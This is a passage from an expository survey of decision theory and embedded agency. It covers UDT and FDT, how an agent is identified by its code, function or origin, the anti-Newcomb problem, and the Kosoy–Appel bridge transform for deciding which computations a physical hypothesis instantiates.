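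Part of this expectation comes from the universal prior. Suppose a universe has 1,000 bits of laws and contains an agent of 20,000 bits. Adding a second copy of the agent might take 50 bits, while adding a different agent of the same length takes 20,000. The universe with two copies is therefore 2^19,950 times more probable than the universe with any particular different agent of that length. The universes with different agents may still, taken together, outweigh the universe with two copies by a factor of about 2^50. If each observation of the second agent behaving as the first would halves the remaining weight on different agents, the odds are even after about 50 observations. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that a universal prior always creates some statistical dependence between an agent's policy and its environment.

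A dependence of this kind can exist even if the environment doesn't contain the agent. For example, a universe's laws might produce both the agent's action and the weather on a distant planet from a common source. The action would then be evidence about the weather, although nothing on the planet runs or predicts the agent. Kosoy had rejected ordinary conditioning in her first metric to avoid this kind of mistake. The hypotheses also still identify the agent's actions by position in the history, so these agents don't have to search a universe's run for the place where it computes their decisions.

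Meulemans and colleagues show that, if the true universe is among an agent's hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that actually occurs. The agent can still go on believing that an action it never takes would lead to disaster, and so never take it. Their theorem about several such agents therefore guarantees only that they approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of the others.

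## What counts as the agent: its code, its behaviour or its origin

A location criterion needs a description of the agent it is meant to find. The proof-searching agent uses its own source code, which it obtains by quining, and works out what follows if this code returns a certain action. We could instead describe an agent by its behaviour, so that every program with the same outputs counts as the agent. We could also describe it by its origin, so that the agent is whatever a particular designer or factory produced.

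### Two programs that agree on Mondays

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

Suppose it is Monday, the agent runs a program S, the other player runs a program T, and both programs receive the day of the week as input. On Mondays, T runs a translation of S into another programming language and returns the result. On all other days, T cooperates without calculating anything, and S defects because it can prove that T will cooperate anyway. The two programs therefore make the same move on Mondays and different moves on other days.

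| What counts as the agent | Does T count? |
|---|---|
| any program with the source code of S | no |
| any program with the same output as S on every input | no |
| any program with the same output as S on today's input | yes |
| whatever the designer of S produced | only if the designer also produced T |

If S uses either of the first two descriptions, it treats T's move as fixed and defects. The translation inside T then defects too, and each player gets $1,000. If S counts every program that gives the same output today, it cooperates and each player gets $1,000,000.

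But matching today's output is a bad rule on Tuesdays, because its verdict depends on the choice it should guide. If S cooperated on a Tuesday, its output would match T's, so T would count as the agent and cooperating would look right. If S defected, the outputs would differ, so T would not count and defecting would look right. A better test is whether T's move would match S's whichever move S made, which is true on Mondays and false on Tuesdays. The programs' actual outputs don't show this, but a proof-searching agent can work it out from the text of T. Such an agent starts from its own code but can end up taking account of programs with different code.

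### The agent as a function

Yudkowsky and Soares identify the agent with a mathematical function it computes. In their functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT, the agent asks which output of this function would have the best results. They compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators of different designs on opposite sides of the globe. If one adds 6288 and 1048 and shows 7336, we can be fairly sure the other will show 7336 for the same sum, although a cosmic ray might disturb it. Errors in a predictor's model likewise weaken the prediction's dependence on the function without removing it. A mere correlation with the agent's decision isn't enough for this kind of dependence. If a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, the lesion isn't computing the agent's decision, so an FDT agent ignores the correlation when it decides whether to smoke.

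It is less clear how far the function extends. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that an agent following functional decision theory (FDT) imagines a change in what the theory recommends to everyone, not just in its own disposition. In his example, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, which leaves him worse off than someone who considers only the effects of his own act.

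Schwarz also asks what happens to the function's other values, such as whether S can keep its Tuesday move fixed when it imagines cooperating on Monday. If it can't, an agent may choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. Any answer needs a theory of what follows from a mathematically false supposition, and Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that even FDT's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory one. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is at least possible.

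The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the functional description is also too narrow. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. This predictor doesn't run anything like the player's algorithm, so an FDT agent would presumably take both boxes, even though justifying taking one box was a main motive for the theory. Several commenters replied that taking both is right in this case, because an English player can't change a prediction based on nationality. Abram Demski suggested that there could still be a partial dependence. If a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, supposing that one of them decides differently may imply that the others do too.

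### The anti-Newcomb problem

Kosoy had the opposite worry, that a UDT agent finds itself in too many places. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, she points out that a programmer who builds an AI knows where it is, for example inside a certain robot. Why should the AI consider itself to be something else that happens to have the same code? Her example is the *anti-Newcomb problem*, which another participant had described earlier. Omega fills the boxes as usual, but instead of simulating the player, it simulates what a standard UDT agent would do in the player's place:

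```
1   world():
2       box1 ← 1,000
3       box2 ← 0 if udt() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
4       return box2 + (box1 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0)
```

As before, action 1 is to take only the second box and action 2 is to take both. If the player is the standard UDT agent, agent() and udt() are the same program, and this is the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player with a different decision theory can work out that udt() returns 1, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. A UDT agent that expected this problem would therefore rewrite itself as a different kind of agent if it could.

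One possible remedy is a slightly different version of UDT that proves the simulated version takes one box and then takes both boxes. However, if versions of UDT could tell themselves apart so easily, they might cooperate only with exact copies in the prisoner's dilemma. Each version would also do badly in the problem where Omega simulates that exact version. Kosoy later made the related suggestion that, since a program can refer to itself through different quines, a UDT agent that uses a different quine from the simulated one might do as well as its rivals.

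Her original diagnosis was that source code contains too little information to identify an agent, and that the agent should also take its origin into account. She calls the process that produced the agent, such as a programmer or an earlier version of the agent, its *precursor*. In the anti-Newcomb problem, Omega's simulation returns the same result whichever agent the precursor builds, so the precursor should build one that takes both boxes.

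### Conditioning on the precursor's output

Let P be the precursor, written as a program that takes no input and outputs the agent program. A standard UDT agent S chooses the policy f with the highest value of

E[ world() | S(j) = f(j) for every input j ],

where E is an expected value over logical uncertainty. Kosoy first replaces S with the program that P produces:

E[ world() | P()(j) = f(j) for every input j ].

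This formula works without quining because the agent no longer needs to know its own code. But suppose that the player and the agent Omega simulates both use it. Omega doesn't run P, so the player ought to treat the simulation as fixed. With enough computing power, though, the player may suspect that P produces an agent that uses this formula. If it then supposes that this agent takes both boxes, that suggests that the formula recommends taking both, and therefore that Omega has left the second box empty. The player may therefore take only one box.

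Kosoy prevents this by having the agent imagine that P produces a lookup table:

E[ world() | P() = table(f) ].

The table lists the output of f for every input and does no reasoning, so supposing that P produced such a table gives no information about what the formula recommends. Omega's simulation therefore stays fixed, and the player takes both boxes. If Omega instead runs P and simulates the program it produces, the supposition also applies to the simulation. This is the ordinary Newcomb's problem, and the player correctly takes one box.

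A table for inputs of 300 bits would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so Kosoy replaces the tables with arbitrary programs. The best program might be another agent that uses the same formula and would start the same search again, so she limits the search time. The agent spends a fixed time T₁ searching for the best program π, then runs π on its actual input. To keep the supposition realistic, the agent imagines that P produced a program that waits for T₁ and then runs π. This method is inefficient because the agent ignores its input during the search. Kosoy also considers a version in which the agent chooses only what to return on its actual input, but this fails when the agent's choices on other inputs matter, as in counterfactual mugging.

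These formulas have the agent look for what depends on P's output instead of its own, but working that out may be just as hard. Programmers also can't write formal models of themselves into the AI, so Kosoy planned to replace the programmer with an average over all theories of physics that contain a specification of the AI's hardware, much like the ideal universe in the second version of her intelligence metric.

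### Objections to identity by origin

One commenter thought the anti-Newcomb problem showed only that every algorithm loses somewhere, since Omega can design a problem against any given algorithm. Another gave the example of a world where a proton beam destroys any computer that starts to run the algorithm. Kosoy replied that the beam responds to the algorithm itself, whereas in her problem the payoff depends only on the player's decision. No theory can be best in all problems, but one might be best in all problems where only the decision affects the payoff.

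She conceded that such problems can still target an algorithm. Let X be the correct decision theory, whatever it is, and suppose that Omega penalises the player for making the same choice as a simulated X agent. If X is deterministic, an X agent is always penalised. If X chooses at random with equal probabilities, no other agent can do better. Omega could respond by comparing the probabilities of the player's choices with those of X's choices. To counter this, Kosoy proposed giving the agent random bits that all its copies share and Omega can't see, like a password. A commenter objected that Omega would then no longer be a predictor, but Kosoy pointed out that many decision problems, including Newcomb's, could still be posed.

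The disagreement is sharpest when Omega simulates an X agent in the anti-Newcomb problem itself:

| X's choice | An X agent gets | The best any other agent can get |
|---|---|---|
| one box | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| both boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Kosoy thinks that X should take both boxes. She defines the correct theory as the one a rational precursor would build into its agent, and a precursor who knows that X takes both can't do better by building anything else. The commenter thought that X should take one box because 1,000,000 dollars is more than 1,000. Under Kosoy's standard, no rival does better than X, but every X agent gets 999,000 dollars less than if X took one box.

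Another objection was that agents identified by origin would not cooperate with their copies, which is one of the main things quining makes possible. According to Kosoy, two such agents do cooperate if their precursors are symmetric, because supposing what one precursor produces also determines what the other produces. The version with a time limit can also cooperate with an ordinary UDT agent, by choosing a UDT agent as π. If a copy exists by coincidence, Kosoy's agent treats the copy's move as fixed and defects. She considers this correct because the precursor's decision has no logical relation to the copy.

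Dai thought Kosoy's proposal might apply to a problem he had raised earlier. If most agents in the universe follow UDT, a UDT agent should cooperate with a randomly chosen agent. But humans don't follow UDT yet, so they might gain by building an AI that defects, for instance when it meets an alien AI and each must decide whether to arm itself. Dai concluded that, under Kosoy's proposal, the human-built AI's choice would depend on how closely it thinks its designer's decisions correlate with the alien designer's.

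Another difficulty is that an agent with more computing power than its precursor could simulate P and learn what P produces. It would then have to calculate expected values under suppositions it knows to be false. Kosoy's tentative solution was to calculate these values at a depth of analysis that matches the precursor's computing power, and to use the agent's extra power to search more policies.

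### One variable or two

An early objection to UDT concerned the way theorists write world programs. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent can see whether the second box is full. Omega fills it if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full:

```
1   world():
2       if Predict(S, "full") = 1:
3           return 1,000,000 if S("full") = 1, otherwise 1,001,000
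4       return 0 if S("empty") = 1, otherwise 1,000
```

The objector asked what would be wrong with writing S1 instead of S in line 2, where S1 is a constant that stands for an identical program. The two versions have the same causal structure and return the same amount for whatever S actually returns, but they differ in what would happen if S returned something else. With S in both places, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the second box full finds it empty and gets at most 1,000 dollars. With S1 in line 2, we can keep S1 at 1 while imagining that S takes both boxes, which gives 1,001,000 dollars. So whoever writes the program decides whether the agent should take one box or both, which a decision theory is supposed to settle. The objector agreed that the first version was right, but thought the theory should explain why.

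Dai answered that S is a constant standing for the UDT agent's own code, not a variable. If S1 has the same code, it is the same constant under another name, and the agent can infer that both calls return the same value. Another participant thought that the problem is underspecified if two versions disagree. The objector replied that the physical situation is fully specified and only the consequences of acting differently are missing.

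Dai's answer works for identical code, and proof search extends it to programs the agent can prove equivalent to its own. But the agent still takes both boxes if someone replaces the call in line 2 with its precomputed result, as in the earlier Newcomb program.

### Is there a fact about which algorithm runs?

These arguments assume that the world is already written as a program. MacAskill argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how we interpret them. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each answer if the sign means what it means to us, but it runs the same algorithm as ours if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. If he is right, whether a predictor has simulated an FDT agent, and therefore how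 many boxes the agent should take, would depend on an arbitrary choice of symbols.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, give an electronic example. A gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a low voltage (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only if both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if low means "true".

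Our freedom to choose labels has limits. A gate that turns high into low and low into high computes "not" whether we label high "true" and low "false" or the reverse. We also can't choose the gate's physical description, which is a scientific hypothesis about how its outputs depend on its inputs. If we could, any system could count as computing any computable function. For example, a counter could count as running an agent because a lookup table matches its states to the agent's.

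Some philosophers use a system's surroundings to choose between labellings. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation*, appeal where necessary to the function a system serves in a wider context. *Computation in Context* (2024) argues that a system implements a computation only relative to a way of regarding it that the context makes salient, and that computation is not trivial once we fix that way of regarding it. In Newcomb's problem, the payoffs provide such a context. A commenter on MacAskill's article noted that if a simulation outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent outputs "two boxes", the difference in notation does not affect what Omega puts in the box.

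An agent that uses logical dependence may not need to choose a labelling. Dai argued that a UDT agent never has to determine whether something in the world implements it, because it only draws conclusions about the world from statements such as "S returns 1". Suppose a high voltage in the predictor's output wire fills the second box. If the agent can prove that the wire has a high voltage when S returns 1 and a low voltage when S returns 2, it knows how the money depends on its choice, whether we read the high voltage as "one box" or "both boxes".

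MacAskill anticipated an account based on mappings between physical and computational states, and objected that it would count too many processes as running the agent's algorithm. If some process in the US economy happened to be isomorphic to the algorithm, supposing that the algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agreed that a successful account should not have this consequence. He suggested that what would follow from a different output might be partly subjective, as probabilities are for Bayesians. He also thought that other tasks, such as judging whether an organism is suffering, require facts about which computations are running.

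An agent that requires proofs avoids matches created only by relabelling the economy, just as it avoids them with the counter. If part of the economy did compute S, that part's state would follow from S's output, and a UDT agent should take that into account.

Dai's reply still requires a definite S. An AI's designers can supply one because they wrote the code, but, as Dai acknowledged, people can't read their own. Before a person could use UDT formally, someone would have to say which algorithm the person's brain runs, which would raise MacAskill's question again. Describing the person by origin would not avoid that question, because someone would then have to write the precursor as a program.

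## The bridge transform: which computations a physical hypothesis settles

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed a test that makes precise MacAskill's question about which algorithm is running. On their account, physics runs a computation if the computation's result could not change without the physical facts changing too. A calculator that shows 391 for 17 × 23 runs the multiplication because its display would be different if the product were different. A stone next to it doesn't, since it would look the same whatever the product was.

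In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a test for whether the universe runs a program. We compare how the physical world would look if the program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the world would look the same in both cases, we have no reason to think that the universe runs the program. If the two cases have no possible physical state in common, the universe certainly runs it.

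The proof-searching agent compares only the utility that the world returns, whereas Kosoy and Appel's test compares complete physical states. If a world runs agent() and discards the result, the computer's memory still depends on the agent's output even though the utility doesn't, so the test counts agent() as running. The test also uses beliefs instead of proofs. The *bridge transform* carries out the test by turning a joint belief about computations and physics into a belief about which computations are instantiated.

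### Computational universes and physical states

Let R be a finite set of programs, each of which outputs a symbol from a finite alphabet. A program that needs an input counts as a separate member of R for each input. A *computational universe* is an assignment of an output to every program in R, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. If R contains three programs that output one bit each, Γ has 2³ = 8 elements. Only one element is correct, and the others contain mathematical errors, such as classifying 91 as prime. An agent that hasn't worked out the outputs needs all eight, because it doesn't know which one is correct.

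Programs that never halt are assigned an output too. Kosoy told Filan that this worried her and Appel at first, until she realised that it does no harm. No physical event can ever reveal an output from such a program, so no evidence can contradict the assigned one.

The second ingredient is a finite set Φ of physical states. A state here is normally a complete history of the universe, not its condition at one moment. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one hypothesis can describe the world as particles and another as quantum fields or the grid of a cellular automaton. The states don't have to refer to the agent's observations or actions, so a hypothesis doesn't need the kind of bridge rule that Kosoy and Appel object to.

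A hypothesis connects the two sets by allowing only some pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. Suppose a computer runs a program that outputs a number and shows that number on its screen. A hypothesis that describes this computer correctly allows only pairs in which the number on the screen in x is the program's output in y. Kosoy calls this connection *entanglement*.

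### Beliefs as sets of measures

Kosoy and Appel represent a joint belief by a set of probability distributions over the pairs, rather than the more obvious single distribution. The set expresses *Knightian uncertainty*, and an agent with such a belief judges each option by the worst case in the set.

Kosoy used a sequence of bits to explain the advantage to Filan. The bits at even positions follow a simple rule, and those at odd positions follow a pattern that the agent has never considered. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd bits, for instance by treating them as fair coin tosses. If those probabilities are wrong, the agent may also fail to learn the rule for the even bits. An agent with a set of distributions can learn the rule without assuming anything about the odd bits. Averaging over the set would produce a single distribution and bring back the problem.

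The members of Kosoy and Appel's sets are *contributions*, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. A hypothesis Θ is a set of contributions on the pairs (y, x) that contains every mixture and every limit of its members. If Θ contains a contribution, it must also contain every smaller one. The highest probability of an event under Θ is the largest total weight that any member gives the event.

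In the simplest cases, we just list the allowed pairs, and Θ consists of all contributions that put weight only on them. It leaves completely open which pair is the actual one.

### The definition

Let α ⊆ Γ be the set of computational universes compatible with the physical facts. If every member of α assigns the same output to a program, the physical facts settle that output and the program is instantiated. Otherwise, the program isn't fully instantiated.

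The bridge transform extends the belief about pairs (y, x) to a belief about triples (y, α, x). Br(Θ) is the set of all contributions μ on these triples that meet two conditions:

1. μ(y, α, x) is positive only if y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the contribution μₛ belongs to Θ, where

μₛ(y′, x) = Σ μ(y, α, x), summed over all y and α for which s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α.

The first condition requires the actual computational universe to be among those compatible with physics. In the second, s is a *remapping* that replaces every computational universe y with some s(y). We leave α and the physical state unchanged, discard the weight for which s(y) lies outside α, and then forget α. The original hypothesis Θ must still allow what remains. The outputs of programs can therefore change in any way that stays within α without creating a combination of mathematics and physics that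 Θ excludes.

We work with contributions partly because we throw away weight. The weights that remain after a remapping may add up to much less than 1, and we still need to be able to check whether they belong to Θ.

If μ puts all its weight on one triple (y, α, x), the second condition requires only that each member of α, paired with x, be possible according to Θ. We need the more general form when a hypothesis restricts probabilities as well as pairs.

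### One program that outputs one bit

Suppose R contains a single program that outputs 0 or 1, so Γ = {0, 1} and there are four remappings. The table below shows what each does to a weight on the triple (0, {0, 1}, a), where the program needn't be running, and to a weight on (0, {0}, a), where the program is running.

| Remapping | (0, {0, 1}, a) becomes | (0, {0}, a) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| leave 0 and 1 as they are | (0, a) | (0, a) |
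| exchange 0 and 1 | (1, a) | nothing |
| send both to 0 | (0, a) | (0, a) |
| send both to 1 | (1, a) | nothing |

First, suppose the physical state is a if the program outputs 0 and b if it outputs 1, so the allowed pairs are (0, a) and (1, b). For state a, the triple with α = {0, 1} fails because two of the remappings produce the forbidden pair (1, a). The triple with α = {0} passes because the remappings give either (0, a) or nothing. The same reasoning for state b leaves only α = {1}. In both states α has a single element, so the program is instantiated.

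Now suppose the physics doesn't depend on the program. The only state is a, and it can occur with either output, so the allowed pairs are (0, a) and (1, a). Both triples in the table pass, so the program may or may not be running.

This resolves two cases that caused trouble for decoding maps. A disk that only stores S and X has the same contents whatever S would return, so the physics doesn't determine the output. We can therefore exclude the match without limiting running time. The counter also passes through the same numbers whatever the agent returns, so a lookup table from these numbers to the agent's states is irrelevant.

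### Why a probability distribution is not enough

Suppose next that a hypothesis allows only the pair (0, a). Its universe has only the state a, which could be an eternal lump of rock. The triple (0, {0, 1}, a) fails again, because exchanging 0 and 1 gives (1, a), which the hypothesis excludes. Only α = {0} remains, so the program counts as running in the rock.

| Allowed pairs | Largest α in state a | Does the program have to be running? |
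|---|---|---|
| (0, a), (1, b) | {0} | yes |
| (0, a), (1, a) | {0, 1} | no |
| (0, a) | {0} | yes |

The test compares what would happen to physics if the program's output were different. If a hypothesis excludes every other output, there is nothing to compare, and the program counts as running by default. For an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, every universe therefore counts as running this addition.

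Spreading the certainty over both outputs doesn't help as long as the belief is a single distribution. Suppose the hypothesis gives (0, a) and (1, a) a probability of 1/2 each. Let w be the weight that a contribution puts on triples with α = {0, 1}, and let v₀ and v₁ be the weights it puts on (0, {0}, a) and (1, {1}, a). If we send both outputs to 0, the pair (0, a) receives w + v₀, which may not exceed 1/2. If we send both to 1, the pair (1, a) receives w + v₁, which may not exceed 1/2 either. Adding the two limits gives

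2w + v₀ + v₁ ≤ 1.

If the contribution accounts for all the probability, then w + v₀ + v₁ = 1, and w must be 0. The program therefore runs for certain, although the rock still doesn't depend on it. (A contribution that leaves half of the probability unassigned can still put the other half on {0, 1}, so the failure isn't quite complete.) Knightian uncertainty has no such limit, because Θ contains both the contribution that puts weight 1 on (0, a) and the one that puts weight 1 on (1, a).

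Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that, because certainty alone is enough to make a program count as running, the criterion may seem to describe the agent's knowledge instead of the world. They reply that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical universe, so the universe now contains a record of that fact. Another agent that knows this should agree that the fact is physically manifest. They offer this only as a possible sense in which instantiation is objective and recommend further work on it. The reply covers knowledge that somebody has stored in a memory, but not a hypothesis that assumes an answer nothing in the universe has computed.

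### Where the dependence comes from

The transform is well defined given Θ, but Θ already contains the dependence between computations and physics. Someone who has only a world program (the laws of physics and an initial state) and the source code of S must still judge which physical states go with which outputs of S, as with Dai's mathematical intuition.

Filan asked how much work it takes to specify the entanglement. Kosoy answered that the agent starts from a prior that allows for this entanglement, a different one, or none, and evidence then narrows down the possibilities. She recommends a simplicity prior, which her article with Appel doesn't define. One way to construct it is to adapt Solomonoff's prior, using machines that consult an oracle whose answers are subject to Knightian uncertainty. Under such a prior, a hypothesis that makes the weather on a distant planet depend on S is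 possible, but the extra bits needed to describe the connection lower its prior probability.

Whether the agent recognizes a rewritten copy of itself depends on the joint belief. Suppose the agent's program is S, and Omega runs S′, a rewritten version that always gives the same output. Omega fills a box exactly if S′ returns 1. Two bits then describe a computational universe, the output of S followed by that of S′. If the hypothesis leaves open whether the two programs agree, a full box is compatible with both 01 and 11. Physics then settles the output of S′ but not that of S, so the agent doesn't recognize S′ as its copy. If the hypothesis excludes 01 and 10, a full box is compatible only with 11, so S is instantiated too.

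The proof-searching agent needed a proof that the programs are equal. Here a belief is enough, provided it rules out S and S′ having different outputs but leaves open what their common output is. If it also settled the output, both programs would count as running everywhere.

### Probable, partial and entangled instantiation

Physics may depend only partly on a program. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.4 if the program outputs 0 and 0.9 if it outputs 1, and the hypothesis leaves the output completely open.

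| Lamp | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| off | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Take the triples in which α = {0, 1} and the lamp is on. Sending both outputs to 0 moves all their weight to the pair (0, on), which the hypothesis limits to 0.4, so their total weight is at most 0.4. If the lamp is off, sending both outputs to 1 gives a limit of 0.1. The highest probability that the program isn't running is therefore 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.

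Kosoy and Appel proved this in general for one program with two outputs. The highest probability that the program isn't running equals the overlap of the two distributions over physical states, or

1 − d(φ₀, φ₁),

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the distributions for the two outputs, and d is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* derives the formula by splitting both distributions into the part they share and the parts they don't. In the example, the lamp behaves as if it ignored the program half of the time, coming on with probability 0.8, and displayed the output the other half of the time. No other description of this kind can make the displaying half smaller.

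When a program has more than two possible outputs, the physical facts can partly settle its result. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2, and a lamp lights up if and only if the output is 0. When the lamp is off, α can be {1, 2}, because the physical facts exclude 0 but don't determine whether the output is 1 or 2.

Physics can also settle a relation between programs without settling either program's output. If a lamp is lit exactly when two one-bit programs agree, α can be {00, 11} while the lamp is on. The agreement is then instantiated, although neither program is instantiated by itself. Kosoy and Appel call such computations entangled. They keep the whole set α because a list of programs marked "running" or "not running" would lose this relation.

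Whether physics runs one program may depend on what another outputs. Suppose a computer first runs P. If P returns 0, the computer runs Q and displays Q's output. Otherwise, it doesn't run Q, and the screen stays blank.

| Outputs of P and Q | Screen | Largest α | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | {00} | P and Q |
| 01 | 1 | {01} | P and Q |
| 10 | blank | {10, 11} | P |
| 11 | blank | {10, 11} | P |

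The screen never shows P's output directly, but P is instantiated in all four cases because whether the computer has run Q depends on that output.

The set α doesn't specify where in the universe a computation runs or how many times. Kosoy told Filan that she doesn't think the number of copies is well defined. Two servers in different rooms may look like two copies of a program, but they could stand in the same room, or we could replace them with one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. She sees no clear point at which two copies become one. The bridge transform therefore avoids UDASSA's unequal weights for identical copies, but it determines only whether the world runs the agent, not where.

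### What Kosoy and Appel proved about the transform

The definition expresses the idea that we may change the computational universe in any way that preserves what physics settles. This idea wasn't the original motivation, and Kosoy and Appel write that most of the justification comes from the transform's "pleasing mathematical properties".

One of these is that the transform preserves the original belief, so forgetting α in Br(Θ) gives back exactly Θ. To prove that no part of Θ gets lost, *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* starts with any contribution in Θ and attaches the set α = {y} to every pair (y, x). After a remapping, only the weight that did not move remains. This weight is part of the original contribution, so it belongs to Θ. Every hypothesis therefore allows the possibility that physics settles the outputs of all programs.

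More generally, if the transform allows some α, it also allows every smaller set that still contains y. So the agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because any description of the world might leave out finer details that run further programs. Even a description in terms of quantum fields might be a coarse summary of something smaller. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the framework to an agent in a quantum world. For any history of observations, the highest probability that the universe runs the agent with this history is always 1, so the paper studies the highest probability that it doesn't. What an agent can want is also restricted, because it can never rule out that a computation is running.

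In the other direction, α can contain, in a physical state x, only the computational universes that Θ allows together with x. This generalizes the argument about the rock and implies that anything certain under a hypothesis is manifest in every state.

A more detailed description of physics can reveal more computations but never fewer. Suppose a machine displays a program's one-bit output if a random key is 0, and the opposite bit if the key is 1. If Φ contains only the display, each bit appears with probability 1/2 whatever the program outputs, so the program needn't be running. If Φ also contains the key, the display and key together determine the output, so the program must be running. A map that decrypts the memory would have needed extra bits or running time, but the bridge transform needs neither. Extra detail that depends on the computations only through the coarser state, such as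 random scratches on the display, doesn't change which computations are running.

The same machine shows why the agent must not mix its hypotheses before applying the transform. Suppose the display shows the program's output under one hypothesis and the opposite symbol under another. Each hypothesis by itself implies that the program is running. If we first mix them in equal parts, the display no longer reveals the output, and the program may not be running. Kosoy and Appel proved that mixing can remove information in this way but can't create it. When the hypotheses have separate sets of states, mixing loses no information, because each state belongs to only one hypothesis. They therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, drop Φ, and mix the results using the prior. Every hypothesis then becomes a belief about pairs (y, α), even if one describes particles and another describes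 fields.

The agent can learn a mathematical fact before or after applying the transform and get the same result, as long as it also removes from α the computational universes that the fact excludes. If the outputs of some programs are functions of others, the agent can leave those programs out and calculate their outputs at the end. For example, adding a program that always outputs the opposite of P does not change the result for P. Kosoy and Appel also compare three ways of treating a group of computations. Ignoring the group gives the least information about the remaining programs, treating its results as part of the physical state gives at least as much, and treating them as part of Γ gives the most.

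If we replace the physical states by the sets α and apply the transform again, we get the same verdicts, so α contains everything about the physical states that affects the verdicts. For finite Γ and Φ, the transform is also continuous, meaning that small changes in Θ lead to small changes in Br(Θ). This fails for infinite spaces. Suppose a program's output moves a particle left or right by a distance ε, with no noise. The program is certainly running for every positive ε, because the two positions differ, but it need not be running at ε = 0, where they are the same. Kosoy and Appel think that a weaker kind of continuity still holds.

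These results don't make arbitrary remappings look natural, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that using them "doesn't feel fully principled as of now". Each element of Γ assigns outputs to programs, but a remapping can scramble these elements in ways unrelated to individual programs. The results on quantum mechanics mainly use the fact that remappings can take any computational universe to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed. The article calls the whole framework somewhat tentative.

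Applying the definition literally also takes a lot of computation because there are so many remappings. Ten programs with one-bit outputs give a Γ with 1,024 elements, which has 1,024^1,024 = 2^10,240 remappings. Some hypotheses allow shortcuts, such as using the list of allowed pairs when all the weight is on one triple. Kosoy and Appel mention that the transform's computational complexity still needs to be understood.

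### Gliders in a universe without a grid

Kosoy and Appel illustrate the transform with an agent that cares about the Game of Life. In this cellular automaton, each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally across the grid. The agent wants gliders, but the physical universe may have no grid.

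Kosoy's second intelligence metric dealt with this with a decoding map. The new approach instead defines the agent's goal in terms of computations. Let T₁ be the program that takes the states of a 3 × 3 square of cells and outputs the state of the middle cell one step later. T₂ takes a 5 × 5 square and outputs the state of the middle cell two steps later, and so on. T₁ has 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs and T₂ has 2²⁵, or about 34 million.

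A piece of a game consists of a finite set C of cells at particular times and a function h that assigns each of them a state. It is *admissible* under two conditions:

1. If C contains a cell at some time, it also contains every earlier cell that could have affected it.
2. For each cell in C and each earlier time, every computational universe in α agrees that the appropriate program T, applied to the earlier states, outputs the state that h assigns to the cell.

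The smallest example that involves computation has ten cells: a 3 × 3 square at time 0 and its middle cell at time 1. Suppose the middle cell is dead at time 0 and exactly three of its neighbours are alive. It should come to life, so h assigns it the state "alive" at time 1. The piece is admissible if every member of α has "alive" as the output of T₁ for this square. If any member has "dead", the physical facts don't settle the step, and the universe hasn't run it.

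The agent has a loss L for complete histories of the grid. Given y and α, its actual loss is

min over admissible (C, h) of [max over all complete histories g that agree with h on C of L(g)].

The agent looks for the best piece of a game that physics has settled and assumes the worst about everything outside it. Suppose the loss is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of gliders at time 100. If a computer somewhere simulates a region with three gliders at that time, every complete history containing this region has at least three, so the loss is at most 1/8. If physics doesn't settle any step of the game, the worst history has no gliders and the loss is 1. The goal has to refer to a time after the start, because a piece containing only cells at time 0 is admissible even if nothing is computed.

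This agent cares about which computations run and what they output, not about the material that runs them, so a Game of Life in a computer is as good to it as one played with tiles on a floor. Kosoy accepted this consequence in the interview with Filan. She and Appel suggest treating an agent that wants diamonds the same way, replacing the rules of the game with a theory of physics that defines "diamond". They don't yet know how to do this if the theory involves chance.

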